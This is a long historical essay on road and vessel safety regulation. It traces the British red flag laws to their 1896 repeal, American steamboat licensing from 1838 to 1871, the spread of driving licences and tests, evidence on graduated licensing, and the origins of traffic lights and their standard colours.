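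A horse trotting at 8 miles an hour towards an engine moving at 4 would meet it in about ten seconds from 60 yards away, and in little more than three from 20 yards. On a winding road, though, a walker far ahead of the engine could warn the rider but be unable to signal to the engine's driver.

The committee voted to make 60 yards the maximum, then rejected 100 yards by 73 votes to 35. But the Act as passed made 60 yards the minimum.

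Members had very little evidence. Grey said that there had been fatal accidents and that the engines were "formidable affairs in narrow lanes". Wykeham Martin said that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident, and he had a certificate from the municipal authorities to prove it. Colonel Sykes thought horses were more likely to shy at a heap of stones by the roadside than at an engine. Railway companies had had to report accidents since 1840, but engine owners had no such duty, so nobody could say how many engines there were or how many people they had hurt.

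Some members doubted that detailed rules were the right approach. Warner thought the owner's liability for accidents was the real protection, and Grey secured an amendment that kept the right to sue for damages. Ayrton, who sat for an East London constituency, almost believed that 10 miles an hour would be better than 2 in London, because a slow engine obstructed everyone for longer.

Ayrton also wanted local control in large towns, and the final Act provided for it. Agnew notes that by the end of 1865, London, Cambridge, Dover, Bury St Edmunds and Stoke-upon-Trent had their own orders, one of which allowed engines to move only between 3 and 8 in the morning. The daytime ban had therefore returned in some of the places that engines most needed to pass through, although farmers in open country were better off.

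### The end of the flag in 1878

The 1865 Act was meant to be temporary, but Parliament kept renewing it. In 1873 a select committee recommended a permanent, consolidated law. On 20 June 1877 Colonel Chaplin asked the Commons to approve one.

Chaplin called the flag "an useless precaution" and said the committee had heard evidence that it frightened horses considerably. Another member disagreed, saying that the flag was only a signal to people approaching and that nobody waved it as they passed. A third had no objection to the flag but had heard that it was now often just a coloured rag on a little stick. He scorned Chaplin's substitute, a red hatband with the word "Locomotive" in white letters.

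Chaplin relied on the committee's evidence, but one speaker pointed out that 12 of its 15 witnesses made engines or promoted their use. By Chaplin's account, even the hostile witnesses admitted that horses soon got used to the sight and sound. By 1877 many members were more worried about the roads. One said that a single locomotive had raised the cost of maintaining a road from £23 to £119 a mile. Turnpike trusts were closing, so ratepayers would have to pay for damage that tolls had once covered. Chaplin withdrew his bill after the government said it wanted to reform the highway authorities first (Hansard).

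The government's own law came a year later, and modern accounts disagree about whether it ended the requirement to carry a red flag. According to Solicitors Journal and Mental Floss, the requirement lasted until 1896. Montgomery, in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*, says it ended in 1878, and quotes a motoring writer of 1900 who described the attendant as "shorn of his badge of office".

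The statute supports Montgomery. Section 29 of the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* replaced the whole paragraph about the walker with a new one for England. One member of the crew still had to walk ahead, now by at least 20 yards, and help horses "in case of need", but the new paragraph does not mention a flag. The speed limits and the crew of three did not change.

Section 31 allowed counties and larger boroughs to keep engines off the road for up to eight consecutive hours a day, and to make byelaws "for regulating the use of locomotives upon any highway". Some counties used their byelaws to keep the flag, though it is doubtful whether they had the power to. West Sussex wanted a second man with a flag behind the engine. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) reports that Henry Hewetson, who represented Benz in England, took advantage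 of the lack of a rule on the flag's size. He infuriated the police by giving his young son a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it to carry.

From 1878 no national law in England required a flag, though a local rule might. The national requirement for somebody to walk in front lasted until 1896. It made more difference to motorists than the flag did, because a vehicle could not go faster than the person walking ahead of it.

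The other changes responded to the complaints about road damage. Heavier engines needed wider wheels, and a county could charge up to £10 a year for a licence. Engines used only for farming did not need one.

### Motor cars under a traction engine law

When petrol cars reached Britain in the 1890s, the law covered them too, because it applied to vehicles driven by "any other than Animal Power". A two-seater that weighed less than its horse-drawn equivalent needed a crew of three and had the same speed limit as a 14-ton engine.

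The police did not always enforce the law. In 1894–5 Evelyn Ellis had a Panhard-Levassor built, which the Science Museum Group describes as the first car imported into Britain. He drove it 56 miles on its first road journey, and is said to have tried to provoke a prosecution, without success. But John Henry Knight, who built his own car at Farnham in Surrey, was prosecuted. In October 1895 magistrates fined him and his assistant for using a locomotive without a licence.

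Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) retells a Kent newspaper's report of a better-known case. On 20 January 1896 a constable at Paddock Wood saw Walter Arnold's imported Benz pass his cottage window at about 8 miles an hour with two people on it. He set off after it and caught up half an hour later. He told Arnold that three people should have been in charge of the car, with one walking in front, but did not mention a flag. He also asked whether Arnold's name was on the car. It wasn't, though Arnold had a licence for a four-wheeled carriage.

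The magistrates fined Arnold 5 shillings on the first charge and 1 shilling on each of three others. Costs brought the total to £4 6s. The fines came to only 8 shillings, which suggests the court did not think he had done much harm. For someone rich enough to import a Benz, the penalty was only a nuisance. A manufacturer was in a harder position because he needed customers who were willing to break the law every time they drove.

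### The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896

A bill to free light vehicles lapsed when the government fell in 1895. Its successor tried again, and the new Act received royal assent on 14 August 1896 and came into force on 14 November. The text in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* creates a class of "light locomotives", which had to meet three conditions:

- The vehicle weighed less than three tons unladen.
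- It drew no more than one other vehicle, and the two together weighed no more than four tons.
- Its construction prevented it from giving off smoke or visible vapour, except from a temporary or accidental cause.

A vehicle that met the conditions was fully exempt from the old Acts. The law treated it as a carriage, so the offence of furious driving in the Highway Act 1835 applied to it. It had to carry a bell or something similar, and a lamp at night. The Local Government Board, the department that supervised local authorities, could make regulations about how these vehicles were built and used. Traction engines stayed under the older law, which Parliament revised in 1898.

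Some members would have accepted the law on furious driving with no fixed speed limit. But one of them explained on 30 July 1896 that policemen judged fury by how hard the horse was working. A good horse could do 12 miles an hour without attracting attention, while a driver who whipped a slow one up to 10 might be prosecuted. A car ran equally smoothly at any speed, so the police had nothing to judge by. Some members wanted a maximum of 10 miles an hour and others 14, and an Irish member proposed splitting the difference. The compromise recorded in Hansard was a maximum of 14 that the Board could lower. Montgomery adds that the Board promptly lowered it to 12, except in Ireland, where the head of the separate Irish board was a keen motorist. The Motor Car Act 1903 raised the limit to 20.

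| | 1861 | 1865 | 1878 (England) | 1896 (light vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open road** | 10 mph | 4 mph | 4 mph | 14 mph or less |
| **Towns** | 5 mph | 2 mph | 2 mph | 14 mph or less |
| **Minimum crew** | 2 | 3 | 3 | no rule |
| **Walker in front** | no | 60 yards | 20 yards | no |
| **Red flag** | no | yes | local rules only | no |

Motorists celebrated on 14 November 1896 with an "Emancipation Run" from London to Brighton. They are said to have torn up a red flag before setting off, although Parliament had dropped the flag requirement 18 years earlier. The gesture probably contributed to the mistaken belief that the requirement lasted until 1896.

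### Did the law cost Britain its motor industry?

The red flag has become shorthand for a rule that stifles an invention. Marsden quotes a writer who thought the 1865 Act "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport in Britain" for over 25 years. This is partly true, but the dates don't fit very well.

Karl Benz patented his three-wheeled car in 1886, so for the law's first 21 years nobody had a practical petrol car to sell, and the Act could hold back only steam vehicles. It did not stop traction engines, the steam vehicles it was written for. In the 1877 debate, Chaplin cited the manufacturers' unanimous testimony that the use of traction engines had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before.

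The law clearly stood in the way of light steam carriages for passengers, because nobody would pay to travel at 4 miles an hour. One of the speakers in 1877 hoped to see such carriages running at 9 or 10, which the Act of 1861 would have allowed. But an earlier generation of steam carriages had failed before the law was passed, and their services were long gone by 1860. Agnew cites a newspaper report that a carriage built by Walter Hancock carried 2,980 passengers in about a month in 1836, on 158 trips between the City of London and Paddington or Islington. The same speaker in 1877 recalled a service near Glasgow in the 1830s for which the road's trustees had raised the tolls. They then covered the road with broken stone, until the strain burst the carriage's boiler and killed the passengers (Hansard). Steam carriages were also slower than the railways.

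The best evidence against the law concerns petrol vehicles. Edward Butler patented a petrol tricycle in 1884, before Benz's patent, and had one running by 1888. According to the National Motor Museum's *Motoring Firsts*, he abandoned plans to produce it because of the "Red Flag" Act. By then, the obstacles were the speed limit and the requirement that someone walk ahead of the vehicle. Frederick Bremer began building the first British four-wheeled petrol car in 1892, but it did not run on a public road until December 1894. The museum puts the number of cars in Britain at 14 or 15 at the end of 1895 and at roughly 700 to 800 in 1900. This fiftyfold increase looks as if the law had been holding the market back, though numbers tend to multiply quickly from such a small base, and cars were also getting better.

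Comparing Britain with other countries helps test whether the law held it back. France had no such restriction and was well ahead by the mid-1890s, which is why Ellis bought a Panhard. But the United States also lagged behind western Europe, and it had no national red flag law, though some states passed their own. Britain was also slow because coal was cheap and plentiful and its engineers were very good at steam, so they had less need of an engine that ran on oil or gas.

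If the law had been the main obstacle, Britain should have caught up with France fairly soon after repeal in 1896. British roads did fill with cars before 1914, but France continued to build the most vehicles in Europe. The law could still be to blame for this, because French makers had used their head start to gain experience and customers. But that head start was short. The law can have held back petrol cars for ten years at most, from Benz's patent to repeal, and for much of that time there were few cars to buy anywhere.

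Parliament also acted fairly quickly once cars arrived, changing the law within about two years of Bremer's first drive. The first British motor companies were already forming in the winter of 1895 to 1896, in expectation of the change. The old law probably put Butler out of business, and it kept other people from trying, but it is much harder to show that Britain lost an industry because of it.

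## Licences for the people in control, from steamboat pilots to car drivers

The red flag law set the size of an engine's crew but did not require any of them to know how to drive. American lawmakers had addressed the competence of steamboat crews earlier, because an engineer who let the water in a boiler run low could kill everybody on board.

### American steamboats, 1838 to 1871

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, a steamboat built for speed, exploded just after she left a landing at Cincinnati. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* estimates that she had more than 300 passengers, of whom 117 survived, while other accounts put the dead and missing at about 150. Less than eleven weeks later, Congress passed the first federal safety law for steamboats, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

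The Act required hulls to be inspected every year and boilers every six months. A federal district judge appointed the inspectors, who could have no financial interest in making engines or boilers. An inspector, paid five dollars by the owner, certified "his or their opinion" that the boilers were sound and fit for use. The Act did not define "sound" or prescribe a test, so one inspector could pass a boiler that another would have condemned. Judges knew little about steam, and most people who did were disqualified because they built engines for a living.

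The Act was just as vague about the crew. Owners had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", but nobody examined them. The penalties were severe but applied only after a disaster. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. If a passenger sued, a burst boiler counted as proof of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. The threat of prison probably did little to make engineers more careful, since they worked beside the boiler and an explosion could kill them.

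Congress had created a general legal duty before anyone had agreed on a specification, whereas the specification usually comes first. In the mid-1840s a bill in the U.S. Congress proposed a board at every port of entry to examine engineers, but general licensing came only in 1852. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law. On 28 July 1852, 33 days before the Act, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival, and at least 70 people died.

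This time the U.S. Congress defined a safe boiler. Inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure. Water is safer than steam for this test because it hardly expands when the metal gives way. The Act's standard was a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick. It could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch if it had withstood 165, one and a half times that pressure. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one's. A wider boiler made of the same plate is weaker in proportion to its width, so a 50-inch boiler could work at only about 92 pounds.

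Boilers also had to have alloy plugs that would melt and let the steam escape if the boiler got too hot. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, and anyone who weighed down a valve to get more pressure risked a $200 fine and 18 months in prison.

The same inspectors now licensed every engineer and pilot on passenger steamers:

- *Examination.* An engineer had to satisfy them about his character, habits, knowledge and experience. A pilot had to show that he was skilful and trustworthy, and his licence covered only the waters it named.
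- *Renewal.* A licence lasted one year.
- *Revocation.* The inspectors could call witnesses and take a licence away for incompetence or negligence, even if nobody had been hurt. The holder could appeal to a supervising inspector.
- *Reporting.* Engineers and pilots had to point out defects and report serious accidents, or lose their licences.
- *Penalty.* Working without a licence, or employing someone who had none, cost $100 for each offence.

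Before 1852, an engineer could lose his job for refusing an owner's demand for more steam, but from that year he could lose his right to work on any passenger steamer in the country if he gave in.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* compares explosions and deaths with the amount of steamboat traffic. It finds that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first and that the 1838 law did not. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and federal research into boiler technology may have helped more than regulation.

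Enforcement remained weak. The Act placed two inspectors in each of 25 customs districts and nine supervising inspectors over them. The nine met at least once a year to agree on rules, but no central office ran the system. Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* notes that certificates had become fairly uniform by 1858, though this did not guarantee careful inspections.

On 27 April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. Over 1,700 died. The law already prohibited running with an unsafe boiler and limited passenger numbers on long voyages. The penalty for overcrowding, which someone had to sue to collect, was the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger.

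In 1871 Congress therefore focused on administration and created the Steamboat Inspection Service, with national rules, uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to investigate accidents. Inspectors could limit passenger numbers based on the vessel's size. Captains and chief mates now needed licences too, and the federal code in *Title 52 Steam Vessels* lists them beside engineers and pilots. The US Coast Guard does the Service's work today.

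### A five-shilling licence with no test

Britain's first rules for licensing drivers were far less ambitious. The *Motor Car Act 1903* came into force on 1 January 1904, when few people had ever driven a car. Each car had to be registered with a county or borough council and display the number it received. The number plate served the same purpose as the owner's name that the Highway Act 1835 required on carts, but a constable could read it as the car went past.

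Every driver needed a licence, which cost five shillings and lasted a year. The council had to grant one to any resident who applied, unless a court had disqualified him or he was under 17 (14 for a motorcycle). There was no driving test, so somebody who had never sat in a car could legally buy a licence and drive the same day.

Such a licence identifies the driver to the police but is no evidence of skill. A constable could demand to see it, and the owner of a car had to help identify a driver who had committed an offence and refused to give his name. Identification raised the probability of being caught, which is *q* in the earlier brake example.

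The courts could also suspend a licence after most driving convictions, for as long as they thought fit, though not for a first or second offence of speeding alone. Unlike a small fine, a suspension could stop a rich man from driving, although he could still hire a chauffeur. The court wrote convictions on the licence, so later magistrates could identify a repeat offender.

The Automobile Club, later the RAC, supported licences as a means of identification. Veteran Car Run's *An Interesting Read* (2019) describes how the club began offering all motorists a voluntary proficiency test in April 1905. Candidates had to drive in heavy traffic, manoeuvre the car and answer questions on road signs and the law. Paid drivers also had to know more about mechanics, and those who passed could join a register that club members used to find chauffeurs. People looking for work as drivers therefore had more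 reason to take the test than owners who drove themselves.

### The Royal Commission of 1905 to 1906

In September 1905 the government appointed a Royal Commission to review the motor car laws and compare them with those of other countries. The Gazette (1905) lists seven members, including Viscount Selby as chairman and Edward Henry, the head of the Metropolitan Police. The commission held 40 sittings and heard 120 witnesses, according to Hansard (1906). The number of cars was growing quickly. *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, an article of October 1906, gives the commission's figures as 51,000 cars at the start of 1905 and 88,600 sixteen months later.

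The Commission rejected a national driving test as neither desirable nor necessary. John Burns, the President of the Local Government Board, repeated its argument in Hansard (1909) that accidents "are rarely traceable to incompetence to drive". On this view, skilled drivers who were overconfident or reckless caused more of them. Burns was still defending it two years later, saying in Hansard (1911), "It is the too clever driver who runs into other people." He added that taxi and motor-bus drivers did have to pass a severe test.

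The other recommendations followed the same reasoning. The Commission wanted to abolish the general limit of 20 miles an hour and rely on the offence of reckless driving, with a limit of 12 only where local authorities marked it out. It had found that the police in 46 of 88 counties already did not use the speed limit section of the law. The Spectator reported that Henry and one other member disagreed with abolishing the limit. The Commission also proposed a special penalty for being drunk in charge of a car, and a clean licence for drivers who went two years without another offence.

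Little of this became law quickly. Cunnane, in *Royal conclusions*, counts 24 proposals and notes that the 1909 budget adopted the main financial one, which was to pay for the roads with taxes on motorists. In March 1919 a minister told the Commons that his department had still not prepared a bill (Hansard, 1919).

The case against testing depended on how people classified accidents. A witness would call a driver reckless for taking a bend too fast, but a beginner might do so because he did not know how the car would behave. Commercial Motor's *The Vindication of the Motorbus* reported that learners caused two of 275 fatal accidents in 1911 and 1912. Nobody could tell whether two was a small number without knowing how many learners there were or how far they drove. The figure also comes from a defence of the motor bus trade, which tested its drivers, so it is weak evidence about untested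 private motorists.

A second Royal Commission reached the same conclusion in 1929. The Spectator's *Safer Roads* (1929) reported that annual accidents had risen from 27,161 in 1909 to 147,582 in 1928, with more than 6,000 deaths. The magazine agreed that an examination would be useless, because drivers who "cut in" were usually skilful. Commercial Motor's *Comments upon the Report of the Royal Commission* says the Commission preferred a declaration of physical fitness, with a severe penalty for lying. The UK Parliament added fitness rules in the Road Traffic Act 1930 but did not require a test.

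### Paris and the American states

Paris had started examining drivers much earlier, before Britain had any kind of driving licence. A police ordinance of 14 August 1893 required motor vehicle drivers to obtain a certificate of competence, and France made a certificate compulsory nationwide in 1899.

The MP who questioned Burns in 1909 believed that the United Kingdom was the only country to license drivers without proof that they could drive. Most American states did not test drivers either. Massachusetts and Missouri began to license drivers in 1903, but Rhode Island was the first state to require an examination, in 1908. Missouri did not require one until 1952. South Dakota was the last state to require a licence, in 1954, and the last to require an examination, in 1959. Tests therefore took 51 years to spread to all the contiguous states, and for most of that time a driver from a state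 without a test could legally drive in a state that had one.

### The British driving test of 1935

Oliver Stanley, the Minister of Transport, proposed a compulsory driving test in April 1934 as part of a bill that also dealt with speed limits and pedestrian crossings. The motoring organisations were completely hostile. In Hansard's *Road Traffic Bill*, Stanley conceded much of the old case against testing. He accepted that a reckless man could behave himself for half an hour and pass, but said that such a man was on the road already. He was also prepared to assume that beginners caused few accidents.

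He argued that people could teach themselves to start, stop and steer, but not how to behave towards other drivers. The man who stopped for a picnic on a dangerous bend meant no harm but didn't know better. Most people would pass the test eventually, but they would have to learn the rules first, which he saw as the benefit. This answered the Royal Commissions fairly well, because they had treated the test as a way to keep bad drivers off the road and had paid less attention to what people might learn while preparing for it.

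The test applied to anyone who first obtained a licence on or after 1 April 1934. Anyone who had held one earlier was exempt unless a court convicted them of careless or dangerous driving and ordered them to take it. The Act did not become law until the end of July 1934, so the cut-off date was retrospective and people had no reason to rush for a licence while Parliament debated the bill.

Commercial Motor's *Those Driving Tests* put the number of drivers already liable for testing at about 418,000, with roughly 40,000 new applicants a month in spring and summer. The ministry appointed 250 examiners, who would each test no more than about 16 people a day. Even at that rate, clearing the backlog alone would take 105 working days.

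A learner bought a provisional licence for five shillings, displayed an "L" on the car and drove with a qualified driver beside him. The test cost 7s. 6d. and lasted about half an hour. Commercial Motor's *The Road Traffic Act, 1934, Now Law* (1934) lists the test's requirements as starting, stopping, manoeuvring in a confined space, responding to signals and knowing the Highway Code. A learner who crashed the gears could still pass. Anyone who failed had to wait a month to try again.

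Voluntary tests began in March 1935, and Autocar's *Celebrating 80 years of the driving test* names R. E. Beere of Kensington as the first person to pass, on 16 March. The test became compulsory on 1 June. Drivers who were required to take it had to renew their licences every year and, as the minister explained in Hansard (1935), could no longer do so without passing.

The failure rates below are calculated from the differences between running totals that ministers gave to the Commons. The first total is in Hansard's *Motor Drivers Test*, and the last, from after the wartime suspension of tests, is in Hansard (1947).

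| Period | Tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnight to 30 March 1935 | 5,003 | 7.0% |
| To 27 April 1935 | 17,536 | 8.6% |
| To 15 June 1935 | 28,173 | 11.3% |
| To 30 May 1936 | 266,174 | 19.7% |
| To 28 November 1936 | 194,488 | 28.5% |
| November 1946 to April 1947 | 36,469 | 35.7% |

More than nine in ten of the first candidates passed. In Hansard (1935), an MP who heard the figures to the end of April thought they showed that an enormous proportion of existing motorists must be unfit to drive. The failure rate was rising by mid-June and levelled off at about 37 per cent in late 1939. The early volunteers had probably been driving for months, while later candidates were more often beginners. Some were also repeating the test, but Hansard (1936) records that the ministry did not know how many. According to a ministerial answer of June 1936, 25.5 per cent of women and 17.4 per cent of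 men failed in the first year of separate records.

It is much harder to establish whether the test saved lives. The Press and Journal's *UK driving test celebrates 80th birthday* (2015) reports that annual deaths, above 7,000 in 1934, fell by 1,000 within a year of the test's introduction. But the 30 mph limit in built-up areas also arrived in 1935, pedestrian crossings were spreading, and the government was running a safety campaign. Most drivers were exempt from the test, which could affect them only if a court ordered them to take it or if they picked up better habits from newer drivers. It is therefore unlikely to explain much of such a sudden fall.

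### Licensing by stages

Better evidence comes from *graduated licensing*, which introduces new drivers to the road in stages. New Zealand had the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*. Florida followed in 1996, and every American state had some version by January 2012. *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* describes the usual stages:

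1. With a learner permit, the new driver may drive only under the supervision of a fully licensed driver.
2. With an intermediate licence, he or she may drive alone, but not late at night and, in many states, not with young passengers.
3. A full licence removes these restrictions.

Graduated licensing is meant to give beginners practice while keeping them out of the most dangerous situations. In the United States, 16-year-olds crash about four times as often per kilometre as drivers aged 30 to 59. A conventional test can't do much about this, since it measures how a candidate drives on one occasion with an examiner in the car.

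*Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* combined five studies and found 19 per cent fewer road accidents (relative risk 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 0.88). Four of the five studies pointed to a benefit, but the review rated the evidence as low quality, partly because three of the studies only compared accidents before and after the change. In such a comparison, a fall in accidents caused by better cars, roads or policing can be mistaken for an effect of the law.

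Earlier reviews disagree. According to *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 1999 review by Foss covered seven studies and found no reduction in crashes, while a 2011 review by Russell covered 34 and found fewer crashes among teenagers. Neither included a randomised trial. The later result deserves more weight because Foss's search for studies ended in 1997, only a year after Florida's law, when there was not yet much American experience to review.

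Comparing young drivers with older ones over the same period is one way to allow for general improvements. Kaafarani and colleagues did this for a law that Massachusetts introduced in 2007. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reports that crashes fell by 37 per cent among drivers aged 16 and 17, by 25 per cent among those aged 18 to 20, and by 15 per cent among those aged 25 to 29. The law did not restrict the oldest group, so the fall in that group's crashes suggests what would have happened anyway. Relative to that group, crashes were about 26 per cent lower than expected at 16 and 17 (0.63 ÷ 0.85 = 0.74) and about 12 per cent lower at 18 to 20. This assumes that other changes affected all ages equally, which may not be true, since fuel prices and unemployment were changing.

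The main doubt is whether these schemes prevent crashes or only postpone them. Most American states apply the restrictions only to drivers under 18, so a teenager who waits until then can skip the stages. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites many studies that link strong schemes to fewer fatal crashes at 16, but also two, by Masten and Fell and their colleagues, that link them to more fatal crashes at 18. If teenagers are waiting, some 18-year-olds are beginners driving alone at night, and part of the risk has moved to an age the restrictions don't cover. Part of the reduction at 16 may also come from teenagers driving less.

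The fall among drivers aged 18 to 20 in Massachusetts is evidence against complete postponement, though it could hide a rise among those who had waited. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to go through staged licensing and compulsory training, did better in the licence examination than those aged 18 to 24, who were exempt from both. This fits the idea that people who wait are less prepared, but families who pay for early lessons may also differ in other ways.

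Australian graduated licensing schemes typically apply to all new drivers under 25, so teenagers cannot avoid the restrictions by waiting until 18. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) describes the scheme that Queensland strengthened in 2007, with 100 hours of supervised driving and limits on passengers at night.

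## Traffic signals, from a gas lamp in 1868 to three standard colours

Two competent drivers can still collide at a crossroads if they disagree about whose turn it is. At busy junctions in Victorian London, a policeman stood among the vehicles and directed them by hand. Engelsberg Ideas' *How the traffic light changed the world* reports that traffic was killing about one pedestrian a week in the city by 1860 and roughly four times as many by 1866, or about 200 a year. TfL, London's transport authority, puts road deaths at more than 1,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure unless most of the dead were riding or driving.

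### The Westminster signal of 1868

In 1866, John Peake Knight, traffic superintendent of the South Eastern Railway, gave evidence to a select committee on London's traffic. According to VCH Explore's *Westminster Road Semaphore*, he pointed to Paris's stricter traffic rules and wanted regular breaks in the flow so that people could cross. He proposed using railway semaphores, which drivers could see above the crowd. Saxby and Farmer, a firm of railway signal engineers, built one outside the Houses of Parliament. It was over 20 feet high and had three arms, facing Bridge Street, Great George Street and Parliament Street.

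A constable worked the arms and the gas lamp from the foot of the post. There were two positions:

- *Stop.* The arms stuck straight out, and at night the lamp showed red.
- *Caution.* The arms hung at an angle, and the lamp showed green.

The police commissioner, Sir Richard Mayne, explained the signals in a public notice, which Wairarapa Times-Age's *Early Traffic Lights* (1938) quotes. At "Caution", the green light, drivers had to cross "with care and due regard to the safety of foot passengers", so green did not yet mean "go" in the modern sense. "Stop" would appear only when people on foot needed to cross.

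The three arms could not move separately (M@, 2025, *London's Traffic Lights*), so the signal stopped every vehicle or none. This made it closer to a pedestrian crossing than to a modern traffic light. When the arms were down, policemen still had to direct traffic by hand.

Accounts date the signal to 9 or 10 December, probably because it was installed on the 9th and first used on the 10th. The Times described it as newly installed on the 9th, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Chaotic Traffic From Horse-Drawn Carriages Inspired the World's First Traffic Lights*. Engelsberg Ideas says the police first used it on Thursday the 10th, when the new Parliament met.

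In early January 1869, gas from a leaking pipe filled the hollow post. When a constable opened the door at the base to turn off the lamp, the gas exploded in his face. MoneyWeek's *10 December 1868* says it killed him, but most accounts mention only severe burns, and the parliamentary record makes a death unlikely. In March Captain Dawson-Damer, an MP who disliked the signal, asked whether it was safe. He then took up the case of William Blatcher, a policeman who had died after an injury at the same crossing. Hansard shows that a carriage knocked Blatcher down in May 1866 and that he died in October 1867, of liver disease according to the surgeons. Dawson-Damer would probably not have chosen such a doubtful case if the signal itself had killed a constable two months earlier.

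Sources also disagree about when the signal came down. TfL says it was removed after a month, M@ says by the end of 1869, and Engelsberg Ideas says in 1872. It was still there in March 1869, when the Home Secretary defended it in the Commons. The latest date is the most likely, because on 19 January 1872 The Times printed a joke letter, written as if by the semaphore, begging to be removed.

The police had the signal repaired after the explosion and went on using it, though short accounts often suggest that the explosion ended the experiment. The Home Secretary told the Commons that omnibus and cab drivers obeyed the signal because they knew it, and that "less intelligent drivers" of other vehicles were starting to. The district superintendent wanted more signals (Hansard). But the mechanism kept breaking down, and some drivers ignored the arms or did not understand the lowered position,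 which was dangerous for pedestrians who trusted the signal. The signal also saved no labour, because the policemen had to stay.

### Wire, Hoge and Potts

Traffic lights came back in American cities, where cars had joined the horses and streetcars. Car crashes killed over 4,000 people in the United States in 1913, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight*. Several men could be called the inventor of the electric traffic light, depending on whether that means building one, patenting one or putting one into lasting use.

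| | Device | First use | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lester Wire**, policeman | Red and green electric lights | Salt Lake City, 1912 | None |
| **James Hoge**, engineer | Electric signals with a linked switch | Cleveland, 5 August 1914 | Filed 1913, granted 1918 |
| **William Potts**, policeman | Three colours, facing four ways | Detroit, 1920 | None |

Wire's signal drew its electricity from the trolley wires, and an officer changed the lights by hand. Hoge's signal hung over Euclid Avenue at 105th Street in Cleveland, and a policeman operated it from a booth on the pavement. Washington State Magazine confuses the two and says that Wire's made its debut in Cleveland.

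Hoge's patent, *Municipal traffic-control system* (Google Patents), covers a warning system for fire engines as well as a stoplight. Fire engines could travel at 40 miles an hour, and Hoge calculated that people would hear one only 18 seconds before it arrived, too late to clear a crowded street. He therefore connected the junctions to the fire station, which could set off a whistle and a bright lamp along the route. The policeman's main switch was the electrical equivalent of interlocking on the railways. It could supply current to the "Move" signals of only one street at a time, so he could not send both streams of traffic into the junction at once.

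In 1917, Salt Lake City linked the signals at six junctions so that one person could change them all with a single switch. But Wexler writes in *Stop, Go, Caution* that two-colour lights still changed from green to red without warning, so drivers close to the junction had no time to react. Potts added an amber light. The Henry Ford's *First Tri-Color, Four-Directional Traffic Signal, 1920* places his first signal at Woodward Avenue and Fort Street in Detroit. He could not patent it because he worked for the city.

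Garrett Morgan, a Cleveland businessman, patented a three-position signal in 1923, and General Electric reportedly paid him $40,000 for it. This is probably why he is often credited with inventing the traffic light, although Wire, Hoge and Potts all had working lights before then.

### Cities where red meant go

In February 1920 New York began directing traffic from towers in the middle of Fifth Avenue. John Harriss, the deputy police commissioner in charge of traffic, paid for them himself. Stuff Nobody Cares About's *Old New York In Photos #154* reprints the code:

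- *Red.* Traffic on Fifth Avenue moves, and the side streets stop.
- *Yellow.* Everyone stops, to clear the junctions.
- *Green.* The side streets move.

Each colour applied to both streets at once. Drivers on the side streets stopped on red and went on green, as train drivers did, but drivers on Fifth Avenue had to do the opposite. The system still worked well for people who had learned it. Traffic moved for a minute and a half on the avenue and a minute on the side streets, and the trip from 57th to 34th Street, which could take 40 minutes before, fell to about 10.

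The signals became more confusing as the city added more of them. In 1924 Harry Robbins complained to The New York Times that orange now meant go on the avenue. A northbound driver had to stop for a green light at 42nd Street and go on a green light at 65th. A city law ended this on 27 April 1925 by making red mean stop and green mean go (Stuff Nobody Cares About, *Old New York in Photos #19*, 2012).

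The longest disagreement was over what amber meant. A 1934 article, reproduced in the Federal Highway Administration's *Where Was the First Walk/Don't Walk Sign Installed?* (2023), lists cities that used amber to warn drivers that the signal was about to change. Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco used it to tell pedestrians to cross. A driver used to amber as a warning might therefore speed up in San Francisco at the moment pedestrians stepped off the kerb.

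The order of the lights varied too. In an Irish neighbourhood of Syracuse, New York, residents kept vandalising signals that put red, which they associated with Britain, above green. The city gave in and put green on top. This could mislead visiting colour-blind drivers, who relied on the position of the light.

### How red, amber and green won

Railways already used red and green signals, and Robbins argued that thousands of people knew the colours from the subways and suburban lines. *American engineering standards committee* (1922) records that a national committee on signal colours met in New York in November 1922, with 39 members from government departments, trade associations and technical societies. A. H. Rudd, a railway signal man, told engineers in New York that year that theatres should stop putting red lights over their exits, since an exit was not a place of danger.

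In 1924, the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety recommended red for stop, yellow for caution and green for proceed. Kittelson (2023) also lists purple for intersections, which did not last. The conference could not force cities to comply.

A fuller standard came from a survey of more than 100 cities in 35 states. American Engineering Council's *Street Traffic Signs, Signals, and Markings* (1929) found that the variety "causes great hazard and delay" and proposed these meanings:

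1. *Red.* Stop before the intersection and wait for green.
2. *Green.* Permission to go, "subject to the safety of others" or a policeman's directions.
3. *Yellow, after green.* Stop, unless the car is already too close to do so safely.

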